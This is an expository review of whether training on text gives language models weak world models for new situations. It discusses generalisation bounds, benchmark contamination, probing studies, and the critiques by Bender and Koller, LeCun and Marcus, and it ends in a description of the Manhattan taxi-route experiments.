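# Out-of-distribution generalisation in language models: whether training on text gives weak world models for new situations

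## What counts as a new situation, and what a world model is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, after training on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. It can answer questions, write programs and solve problems, including many that appear nowhere in that writing. *Out-of-distribution generalisation* is how well it handles unfamiliar cases. One long-standing argument holds that it should handle them badly, because training on text gives a network only a coarse picture of how the world works. That picture would be good enough for cases similar to the training data but would fail for cases very different from it. The usual reply is that predicting text well eventually requires a good model of whatever the text describes.

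Both sides rely on two loosely used terms, "world model" and "new situation". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, complain of heated debates in which nobody could tell what the disagreement was about. "New situation" is no clearer, since almost every sentence is new in some respects and almost always familiar in others.

### Where a model's training data come from

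Training starts with next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (billions of numbers in a large model) to lower the average penalty. Because the penalty is averaged, a pattern that occurs a million times affects the weights far more than one that occurs twice.

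That mix of examples, with their frequencies, is the training distribution. Test cases are in-distribution if they come from the same mix, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one whose cases are rare or absent in training. Strictly speaking, the terms describe sources of examples rather than individual examples, since any large corpus can contain an odd sentence.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller, more specific dataset, often questions with good answers, and usually with the same next-token penalty. A type of puzzle that hardly exists on the web can become familiar after a few thousand of these examples. Reinforcement learning changes the training more. The model writes its own attempts at a task, a program or a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores. The model therefore learns partly from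 its own output, and the target is success at the task instead of agreement with a human text. This makes results from a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning weak evidence, in either direction, about what next-token prediction on text can teach.

### Four kinds of novelty

A test can differ from the training data by using new wording, combining known parts in a new way, being longer, or requiring a new rule. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built an artificial language that lets an experimenter introduce each of these differences separately. Its texts are short strings of letters. An operation called F1 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another operation, F2, moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA.

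| Novelty | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | APPL, apply F2 twice | The same request with an unknown symbol between two letters |
| New combination | F1 then F2; F2 then F1; F2 then F2 | F1 then F1 |
| Greater length | Strings of four letters, such as APPL | Strings of five letters, such as APPLE |
| New rule | F2 only | F1 |

In ordinary language, these kinds of new situation usually overlap. A longer word problem almost always contains new combinations too, and paraphrasing a problem can change how hard it is. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a 2022 review, uses a different division, with six types of generalisation found in the literature, including transfer to other languages and to other subject areas.

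The new rule changes the correct procedure, whereas new wording, combinations and lengths only require the model to apply the same procedure to new inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction between a change of inputs and a change of task. If a spam filter trained on one person's office mail is then used on private mail, its inputs are new but its task is the same. If it must detect hoaxes instead, its task is new. Old habits can hurt performance on a new task. For example, in a version of noughts and crosses where three in a row loses, every position looks familiar, but the best move in many of them has changed.

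A fair test of a new rule also has to supply the rule, by stating it, showing examples, or letting the model discover it by trial and error. A network trained only on F2 cannot infer what the symbol F1 means, and neither could a person, so its failure would not be evidence about the quality of its world model.

### Total variation distance, and a bound on test error

There is a standard way to put a number on the difference between two distributions. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any one set of examples. For distributions P and Q over separate items x it is

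$$TV(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share nothing. Suppose 99% of the training text uses one cipher and 1% uses another, the test text is split evenly between them, and the encoded messages otherwise come from the same source. The distance is then half of |0.99 − 0.50| + |0.01 − 0.50|, which is 0.49. Both ciphers appear in training, so the distance comes entirely from the change in their frequencies.

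Zhao and colleagues use this distance in a theorem. Let B be the largest possible loss on one example, n the number of training examples, and δ a small chance of an unlucky sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{test}\le \hat R_{train}+2B\cdot TV+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

In words, the expected test error is at most the average training error, plus a term for the shift between distributions, plus a term for chance in which training examples were sampled. If each answer is either right or wrong, B is 1. With 10,000 training examples and δ at 0.05, the sampling term is about 0.012. The shift term in the cipher case is 0.98, so for a model with no training errors, the bound guarantees only that the expected test error is at most about 99%. Once the distance reaches 0.5, the shift term alone is at least B, the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

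Some of this weakness is avoidable. The proof uses an inequality for functions that range from −B to B, but the loss ranges only from 0 to B, so the bound needs only B times the distance. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of teaching slides, gives a related result in which the distance appears once instead of twice, and this sharper bound becomes uninformative only as the distance nears 1.

Even when the bound is tight, it is only an upper limit on how much error can rise, as two imaginary models show. One decodes the common cipher perfectly and always fails on the rare one. It errs on 1% of the training distribution and 50% of the test distribution, a rise of 0.49, which equals the distance between them. The other decodes both ciphers perfectly, so its error doesn't rise at all, though the distance is still 0.49. A small distance therefore guarantees that error can rise only a little, while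 a large one allows a large rise without implying it. Zhao and colleagues offer the theorem as the foundation for a stronger claim, that the distance governs whether chain of thought (the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer) succeeds. The theorem doesn't prove that claim, so the support for it has to come from their experiments with ciphers.

The proof also has a gap. Its sampling term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent draws is likely to be from the true mean. The inequality applies to a function fixed before sampling, but a trained network is chosen *because* it fits the sample. For example, a program that stores 10,000 six-letter training strings with their answers, and answers every other string wrongly, has zero training error. If the test comes from the same distribution as the training data, the distance is also zero,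 and the theorem as stated would give an error rate of about 1.2% or less. But if all 308,915,776 six-letter strings are equally likely, the program gets nearly all of them wrong.

The standard fix is to add a term for the flexibility of the whole class of functions from which training selects one. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) uses a measure of how well the class can fit random noise, and Tian's version has a term with the same purpose. For networks large enough to memorise random answers, these terms tend to be so large that the bound again guarantees nothing. A simpler fix is to measure the error on examples from the training distribution that were not used to choose the weights. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, but the resulting bound still covers only the shift that the distance measures.

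### Why nobody can measure the distance for a large model

The most obvious obstacle to measuring the distance is that developers of the leading models seldom publish their training data, which Zhao and colleagues concede prevents a full estimate in realistic cases. Publishing the data would not solve the problem, because the distance compares exact items. If every addition problem in training is about apples and every one in the test is about pears, the two distributions share no text and the distance is 1, although the arithmetic is the same. Mansour and colleagues call a bound of this kind "not informative" because the distance can be large even when adaptation is easy. They replace the distance with one that registers only those differences on which two candidate functions could disagree. But most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulate from this line of work contain at least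 one term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

Web text comes from so many sources that it contains at least a little of nearly everything. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution as blurred for models trained on such text.

Researchers therefore work with substitutes. Some use problems published after the training data were collected, or keep their test problems private. Others alter a well-known problem so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. Still others train a model from scratch on data they control completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a network letter by letter on simple stories written by GPT-4, which contain almost no spelling mistakes, and then tests it on stories with typing errors in a chosen share of the words. Such text is clearly new to the network,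 but the network is small and was trained only on children's stories, so the results may not carry over to a model trained on much of the internet.

### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data, can make the other substitutes unreliable. A recent publication date gives limited protection, because a newly posted problem may be an old one with its details changed.

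In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how common this is in Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They searched all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of the general text, around 260 gigabytes in total. They looked for exact copies and for *semantic duplicates*, training items so close in substance to a test item that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Software retrieved the nearest matches and a second language model judged them. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single filter that developers commonly use to remove test problems caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

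The reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since corrected the error. It was found only because the data were public, so there is little reason to think that Olmo is worse in this respect than models whose data outsiders cannot search.

Keeping half of a benchmark secret gives little protection against inflated scores if problems like the public half circulate in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, but accuracy on a separate benchmark of detective stories stayed near 28%. They call this shallow generalisation, where practice on some of a benchmark's items helps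 with its unseen items but not with related tests.

The evidence that the gain is limited to the benchmark is weaker. Random guessing scores about 24% on the detective stories, so a lack of improvement there proves little. The gain from the Python exercises also extended to a different set of programming problems, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. The evidence for a gain within a benchmark looks stronger. In a more realistic trial, each of the 125 practice problems had four rewritten versions among 10,000 training examples, a rate based on what the Olmo search had found for the Python exercises. In all three models tested, accuracy on unseen MuSR problems ended 10 to 11 percentage points higher than with clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

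Contamination mostly distorts results in one direction, because it can make success on a supposedly new problem look more impressive than it was. Failure on a problem that the model may have practised is, if anything, more telling. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as a debunking, and they raise the objection to their own project that developers may not need out-of-distribution generalisation if they can include every common task in the training data. That could be a good way to build a useful product, but it would leave open what happens with uncommon tasks.

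### State, world model and probe

Suppose a network receives games of noughts and crosses only as lists of moves, with the squares numbered from 1 to 9. The state of a game is whatever determines what can happen next, which here means the mark on each square and whose turn it is. The lists 5, 1, 9 and 9, 1, 5 are different texts, but both lead to the same state, with crosses in the centre and one corner and a nought in the opposite corner. There are 255,168 possible games but only 5,478 positions. World models are expected to matter for new situations because a network that works out the position can handle an order of moves that was not in its training data, while one that has only stored lists of moves cannot.

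A world model is an internal representation of a domain's state and how that state changes, which a network uses to predict or to act. The phrase has a history in reinforcement learning. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a large network to compress and predict a game environment, then trained a small controller that relied on it. A recent survey with the same main title, *World Models* (2026), keeps the dependence on an agent's actions in its definition and adds that the model need not reproduce the world in full detail. Li and colleagues deliberately use weaker criteria, which cover the representation of a state but leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network can meet them without being able to simulate a move.

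To look for a state inside a network, researchers use a probe, a small predictor trained on the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. They run the network on many games, record the activations after each move, and train the probe to predict from them, say, the mark on square 5. Then they check it on games that the probe has not seen. Li and colleagues write the requirement as an equation. Let w be a game, α(w) its list of moves, f₁ the first part of the network, and φ(w) the true position on the board. The activations contain a model of the position if some simple function g, the probe, satisfies

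$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi(w)$$

at least to a good approximation. The word "simple" does a lot of work here. A powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from the list of moves by itself, and its success would then be a fact about the probe. For a similar reason an equally simple function must *not* be able to read the position directly from the input. This check matters for language models. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of countries and capitals, so Li and colleagues do not accept a readable map inside a language model as proof that the network learned one.

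A state that a probe can read may still play no part in what the network does. Imagine a network that keeps the board position in one half of its activations and computes its next move entirely from the other half. The probe would score perfectly, and the position would be idle. To show use, Li and colleagues require a link to the output. Write z for the activations, f₂ for the rest of the network, and h for some aspect of its output, such as which squares it treats as free. There must be a function φ₂ for which

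$$h(f_2(z))=\varphi_2(g(z))$$

so that the position the probe reads settles that aspect of the output. Experimenters test this by intervention. They change the activations until the probe reads a nought on square 5 where there was an empty square, and watch whether the network stops proposing square 5. Li and colleagues' own example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. When the experimenters held that neuron at zero, the network continued reviews in a negative tone, and when they held it at one, in a positive tone.

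On this definition, correct behaviour does not show that a system has a world model either. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move lists, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. Other researchers judge by behaviour alone, as in the tests on Manhattan taxi routes. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same network, and both allow for degrees, since a network may combine a usable representation of the state with crude shortcuts. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems contain at best *local* world models, which work for only some kinds of input. If so, a successful intervention on familiar games would not show whether the network has a world model for unfamiliar ones, and Li and colleagues suggest repeating the test on internal activations that ordinary inputs never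 produce.

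## The argument that text gives a coarse model of the world

The argument has three premises about training, from which two conclusions follow:

1. Text records only part of what people perceive and do.
2. Next-token prediction rewards a distinction only as far as it helps to predict the next token.
3. Common situations make up most of the training text.
4. A model trained this way therefore has a coarse picture of the world, with little detail wherever text is silent, the next token does not depend on the detail, or examples are few.
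5. It therefore fails in new situations that depend on such detail.

This argument combines versions from several writers who emphasise different premises, so a reply to one version often doesn't address the others. The last step also needs a condition, because coarseness causes a failure only if the new situation depends on something the model left out. A coarse model can be exactly right for some purposes. For example, LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe neural networks that predict lift and drag without a detailed simulation of the flow.

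### Packing a suitcase

Someone has to pack a slim umbrella 60 centimetres long, a bottle of wine, a pottery bowl and a thick jumper in a cabin suitcase that measures 55 by 40 by 20 centimetres inside. The umbrella is longer than the case, but the diagonal of the floor is √(55² + 40²), or about 68 centimetres, so the umbrella fits diagonally. A model that has learned Pythagoras' theorem from text can work this out from the measurements.

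The bowl is harder. The person packing feels how far the jumper squashes before it pushes back, sees that the rim of the bowl is touching the bottle, and can tell whether the lid is pressing on wool or pottery. Almost nobody writes this down, because readers who have packed a suitcase don't need to be told. A typical writer would say only that they wrapped the bowl in a jumper and shut the case. Now suppose the packer has only a thin raincoat instead of the jumper, and the case will travel standing on its end. Whether the bottle slides down and breaks the bowl depends on friction, the gaps between the items and how much the cloth gives, all of which writers usually leave out.

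### Three explanations for one failure

If a language model gives bad advice about the bowl, there are three possible explanations, which the argument doesn't distinguish. The missing-content explanation is that nobody wrote down how the cloth behaves. The objective explanation is that a network can ignore the layout and predict just as well if the next sentence is nearly always about zipping up the case, however the bowl was lying. This could be true even if every account described the layout in full. The coverage explanation is that nearly all the accounts are about clothes and hardly any are about crockery. This could be true even if the accounts were complete and their endings depended on the layout.

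| Explanation | Where failures should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | Where the answer depends on facts that text seldom records | Adding those facts, through measurements, images or touch |
| Objective | Where a distinction matters to the task but not to the next token, even if the text is complete | Training on the same data for a different target |
| Coverage | Where examples are rare or too uniform, even if the text is complete and the distinction helps prediction | More varied examples of the same sort |

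The objective and coverage explanations can be hard to separate, because the training penalty is an average over the data. Suppose that 1% of the accounts end with a broken bowl, and that the layout always determines which ones. A network that doesn't use the layout, and gives the word "broke" a probability of 0.01 every time, has an average penalty of about 0.056 at that word, so using the layout could reduce the penalty by at most that amount. If half the bowls broke, using the layout could reduce it by up to 0.69, about twelve times as much, even though the objective is the same.

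An experiment to tell the three apart would need a simulator with a record of everything in the suitcase. It would start from a network trained by next-token prediction on short accounts, mostly of clothes, and make one change at a time:

- To test missing content, add the stiffness and friction of each item to the accounts, but penalise the network only for its predictions of the original words. Otherwise the change would alter the objective too.
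- To test the objective, keep the accounts as they are and train the network to predict from the first half of each one how it ends.
- To test coverage, replace some of the accounts of clothes with accounts of crockery and keep the total number the same.

Each network would then be tested on the same unfamiliar loads, described in the style of its own training accounts. Some changes may work only in combination (measurements of jumpers won't help much with bowls), so a full version would train a network for each of the eight combinations.

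An easier way to rule out missing content is to choose a domain where the text leaves nothing out. A list of moves completely determines the position in a board game, so missing content can't explain why a network loses track of the position. Showing that missing content *is* the cause is much harder, at least with written tests. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, argues that if a task has a written question and a written answer, a model could in principle learn some solution to it from writing. His examples of things that are hard to put into words are faces, smells and physical pain, and a written exam can't test the parts of them that words fail to capture. Written benchmarks will therefore tend to miss the gaps that missing content would cause.

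### The octopus

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) gives the purest version of the missing-content explanation. The paper grew out of a 2018 Twitter argument, which Neon Vagabond's *To Dissect an Octopus* traces to a blog post and a response to it. In the paper's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics but knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

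A accepts the octopus's small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", and the same reply satisfies A. When a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot give useful advice. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into a demonstration of it.

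Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent is always about something outside language. A system that receives only text gets the expressions but not the intents, and more text doesn't supply them.

This is a claim about meaning, and by itself it doesn't predict any wrong answers. To get that prediction, Bender and Koller argue that because people constantly have new things to say, an octopus that hasn't learned what the messages mean would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But the octopus could instead extract rules and relations from the messages and apply them to messages it has never seen. Bender and Koller allow it a little of this, such as treating coconuts like mangoes because the words occur in similar contexts, but they don't show that it could do no more.

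The bear example also doesn't separate two possible reasons for the octopus's failure, that it has seen too little text or that text alone can't teach it enough. The octopus has overheard only two people chatting about their daily lives, so it may never have seen advice about bears, whereas a model trained on the web has read a great deal of it. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text doesn't matter. They have a good case about reference, the link between words and things, since no number of messages would show the octopus a coconut. But A needs usable advice, which people often pass on in writing.

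It is unclear what evidence would count against the thesis. Bender and Koller consider programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. They write that if these programs ever matched ones trained on real translations, the result would either seem to contradict their thesis or mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of the thesis who chose the second explanation could give it for success at any written task, and the thesis would then predict little about how models perform in new situations.

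Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained purely to predict strings. Another of their examples is a model trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and then asked to execute a program without ever having seen one run. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the expected outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a learner equipped to interpret the tests would have partial grounding, meaning some link between symbols and what they stand for. They say much the same about text paired with photographs.

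### LeCun on language and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award and left Meta to found AMI Labs, objects both to what text contains and to predicting it token by token. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, contrasts "word models" with "world models". According to Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, the paper claims that token prediction cannot produce the structured representations that planning and reasoning need. LeCun's alternative is to predict an abstract representation of what happens next instead of the next word. A preview of the paper, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, describes common sense as a collection of models of what is likely, plausible or impossible. In LeCun's view, people and animals seem to acquire this knowledge through observation and very little interaction.

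Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that in July 2026 Yann LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. One version of his figures appears in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, from the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. In that version, a typical model trains on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, which he rounds to nearly 100 terabytes. Another version, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, has about 100 terabytes of text and an optic nerve that carries about one megabyte a second, or 58 terabytes over 16,000 hours.

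So the child is ahead on one set of figures and behind on the other, and the totals are similar in both. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text is far less repetitive. LeCun's case depends more on which facts each source contains, such as how a jumper squashes. An essay published by Imminent, a translation company's research centre, makes this point better, calling language a very low-bandwidth way to transmit information and noting that pictures, maps and muscle memory express some things more easily. It also notes that no picture can show "either Picasso or Twombly", so a model trained only on video would have gaps too.

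LeCun told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he calls them "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. He makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning consists more or less of manipulating symbols.

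These exceptions don't help decide between the three explanations, because all three predict them. A mathematics problem can be stated completely in text, software can check many of the answers so that training rewards success directly, and practice examples are plentiful.

He also often cites the limits of machines in the physical world. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours. This shows that current AI struggles with the physical world, but it is weak evidence that training on text is the cause, since developers train self-driving systems largely on recordings from cameras and other sensors.

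### Marcus on chess

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, requires more of a world model than a state that a probe can read. In his 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he defines one as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of entities. His examples include databases, physics engines and an ant's running record of its position as it wanders. He argues that language models never form such a model of anything and always rely on mimicry.

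Marcus's main example is chess, because its rules are stable and are explained all over the web. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried to make that move in a game that a reader sent him. Marcus attributes this to the number of possible positions. There are only 20 after White's first move, so a model can get through the opening with memorised sequences. By the middle of the game there are billions, and a model with no representation of the board starts to make illegal moves. He also beat Grok 3, a 2025 model, at noughts and crosses played with the letters y and z, and Grok carried on playing after he had three in a row.

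Text can record everything about a game of chess, so missing content can't explain Marcus's example. His case must rest on the training objective or on the coverage of the training data, and uneven coverage would produce the contrast he describes between openings and middle games. The example also counts against any simple version of LeCun's exception, since chess is as purely symbolic as mathematics.

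The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one Marcus draws. A network with a crude and unreliable representation of the board would also play good openings and make illegal moves later, so the errors don't show that it has no representation. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Marcus complains that nobody can point to an explicit data structure inside a language model, but Li and colleagues' definition requires only a state that a simple probe can read and that affects the output. He accepts that one network trained on the board game Othello may pass such a test, and he grants in a footnote that any model might qualify on a broad enough reading of "state". His examples come from models of mid-2025 or earlier, and he allowed that other models might do better at noughts and crosses.

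### What text-trained models know about space and time

The best reply to the premise that text leaves things out is that text still preserves a lot of structure. A blind reader can learn from books that red is closer to orange than to blue. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a language model had learned such relations and could connect them to something outside ordinary prose.

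Patel and Pavlick wrote small grids of zeros with a single 1 in each, and labelled every grid by the position of the 1, so that a 1 in the top right corner was "northeast". They gave GPT-3, a text-trained model with 175 billion parameters, examples of some directions, such as north and east, and tested whether it could name others, such as south and west. GPT-3 could have memorised the usual pairings, since the web contains plenty of grids and direction words, so they repeated the test with all the directions rotated. "North" could then label what is normally east. A memorised pairing is useless in a rotated grid, but the directions keep their relations to each other, so south is still opposite north. In a third version they shuffled the labels at random, which destroyed these relations too.

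GPT-3's first answer for directions not shown in the examples was right 30% of the time with normal labels, 29% with rotated labels and 8% with shuffled labels. Random guessing among the eight directions would be right 13% of the time. With three attempts, GPT-3 reached about 60% with both normal and rotated labels. Four smaller models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, were at or near chance on their first answers.

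The results for colours, written as numerical codes, are less clear. GPT-3 scored 23% on unseen colours, 21% when the colour space was rotated and 11% when it was shuffled, although Patel and Pavlick claim over 40% in their discussion. The scoring was also generous, because "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

GPT-3 was far from reliable, but its near-identical scores on normal and rotated grids are hard to explain by memorisation. They count against the idea that an octopus can only store pairs of messages and replies. They also suggest that a model with the right relations among its words may need very little grounding, though they don't refute Bender and Koller on reference, because the examples in the prompt supplied the link between words and positions. Patel and Pavlick could only test concepts that fit into text, and they doubt that a string of numbers could capture complex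 visual input. Text probably can't capture how cloth behaves under a bowl either.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the activations of Llama-2, a family of text-trained models, encode the locations of places around the world. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and recorded the activations at the end of each name. Then they trained a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude from a weighted sum of the activations, and tested it on places not used to train it.

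They report R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average location every time scores 0. Probes on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.911 for the world, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York City. Probes for time also scored well, at 0.835 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.885 for release dates of songs, films and books.

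If the latitudes have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a score of 0.911 still leaves a typical error of about 6 degrees, or roughly 660 kilometres. That is accurate enough to tell Norway from Spain but not to find a street. New York is a small area, so the same probe needs much finer detail to score well there. The network may hold detail that a linear probe can't read, though a more flexible probe did no better on New York. The experiment therefore shows that there is a map, and also gives some support to the literal claim that text gives a coarse one.

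Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the poor result for New York to the obscurity of most of the places, an explanation based on limited coverage in the training text. The score rose from 0.219 in the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.359 in the largest, so the text contained more geographic information than the probe could recover from the smallest model. But the training objective could also be responsible, because few sentences about a school in Queens depend on its exact coordinates. The experiment did not vary the data and the objective separately.

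A sceptical reading of the world map is that the network might store only which country a place is in, leaving the probe to learn where the countries are. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. Their error measure, on which random guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put places from the missing country in roughly the right direction but in the wrong spot, which they call weak evidence that the network represents geography itself. They also acknowledge that earlier researchers had recovered the approximate relative positions of cities from simple counts of which words occur together, but note that those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Gurnee and Tegmark did not run such counts on their own 39,585 places.

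For dates, they also tested whether the model uses the representation. They fixed one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model at a series of different values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written, and the predicted decade changed in all three cases. But they do not claim to have found a causal world model, which would need to represent what happens when somebody moves things as well as where those things are.

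### Predicting text by modelling its causes

The usual reply to the premise about prediction is that the next word often depends on whatever produced the text, so a good predictor has to model that too. A simple example is a till receipt that lists ten prices and then the total. With prices from one penny to £99.99, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists, far too many to memorise, so a network that reliably predicts the totals of new receipts must in some way be adding. The training objective doesn't specify addition, but the network learns it because it lowers the penalty for wrong predictions.

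But the total on a receipt doesn't depend on whether the tomatoes were ripe. A network could predict every receipt perfectly without representing ripeness, and it would then have no basis for responding to a customer who wanted a refund on a bad tomato. The reply therefore limits the premise but doesn't refute it. Prediction can teach a network about causes that affect the text, to the extent that their effects are frequent and no shortcut predicts them equally well.

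Dubois goes further and argues that language models are already restricted world models. He defines a world model by a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for how each action changes the state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the rule is that the token goes on the end. This is correct but proves very little, because a program that adds random tokens also fits the definition.

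His better point is that critics who object to tokens confuse a model's interface with its internal representation. The Llama-2 results suggest that a network whose inputs and outputs are all words can still compute something like a map internally. His paper is a draft opinion piece that he says he wrote with a language model's help. In it, he concedes that current language models cannot achieve LeCun's ultimate goal of planning by simulating the effects of actions in an abstract space.

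The simplest reply to the premise about common situations is that a large corpus also contains a lot of text about rare subjects. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, a subject that takes up one token in a billion still fills 20,000 tokens, about the length of a long pamphlet. A network can also combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways, as GPT-3 sometimes did with the rotated grids. Neither point helps much with a situation that depends on a detail missing from those 20,000 tokens or follows a rule that contradicts the rest of the corpus.

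### Models that train on more than text

All of this describes a model trained on text alone. Developers also train the leading models of 2026 on images, on large amounts of program code, and on tasks where reinforcement learning rewards success. Images and code, like reinforcement learning, therefore make a model's success or failure with the suitcase weak evidence about what training on text alone does.

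Adding images to the training data weakens the premise that content is missing, but only for things a camera can record, such as the rim of a bowl touching a bottle. Images contain little information about weight, friction or how hard a suitcase lid pushes back, and people take far more photographs of packed suitcases than of bowls breaking inside them. Training on images also does not guarantee a reliable model of what they show. Marcus reports that ChatGPT drew a puppy with five legs when asked to draw an upside-down dog.

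Code weakens the premise in a narrower way. Programs and their outputs are still text, but together they completely record a small artificial world, including what each action does. Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests applies here, and more strongly when a model runs its own programs during training and learns from the results.

Reinforcement learning is relevant mainly to the premise about prediction. A distinction that never affects the next word of a human text can still determine whether a program works, and reinforcement learning on programming tasks rewards the model for making it. LeCun's claim that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions is hardest to defend for models trained this way, at least within their training environments. Those environments mostly involve tasks whose results software can score easily, so many everyday situations, including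 most manual tasks, are rare or absent in training.

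## Manhattan taxi routes: valid directions without a coherent map

Street directions are a cleaner test than a suitcase because, like the moves of a board game, they rule out missing content. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks only on such directions and tested whether they had learned the street map of Manhattan. Because these networks never saw natural language, the results bear on next-token prediction and the choice of training examples, and only indirectly on what a model can learn from prose.

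### Routes written as text

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions, no intersection has two exits in the same direction, and the median intersection has two exits. A training example lists the origin and destination, then turns such as N, NE or E, then an end marker. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million possible states.

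Vafa and colleagues started from records of real taxi rides in early 2014. These gave the pick-up and drop-off points, and the researchers generated the routes themselves in three ways:

- *Shortest paths* connect each pick-up point to its drop-off point by the shortest route. This gave 2.9 million routes, or 120 million tokens.
- *Noisy shortest paths* do the same after lengthening the streets by random amounts, as traffic might, in 50 different versions. This gave 31 million routes, or 1.7 billion tokens.
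- *Random walks* start at a random intersection and take random legal turns. This gave 91 million routes, or 4.7 billion tokens.

They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, from scratch by next-token prediction. The network that did best on shortest paths had 89 million parameters, while those for the other two datasets had 1.5 billion. For pairs of origins and destinations not in the training data, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route for 97% of pairs.

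### Why legal turns are weak evidence of a map

Earlier researchers tested for a world model by checking whether a network's top predicted next move was legal. All three taxi networks score almost 100% on this test. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that predicts exactly the set of legal moves after every legal sequence has recovered the whole system, but one that is nearly right may have recovered almost nothing.

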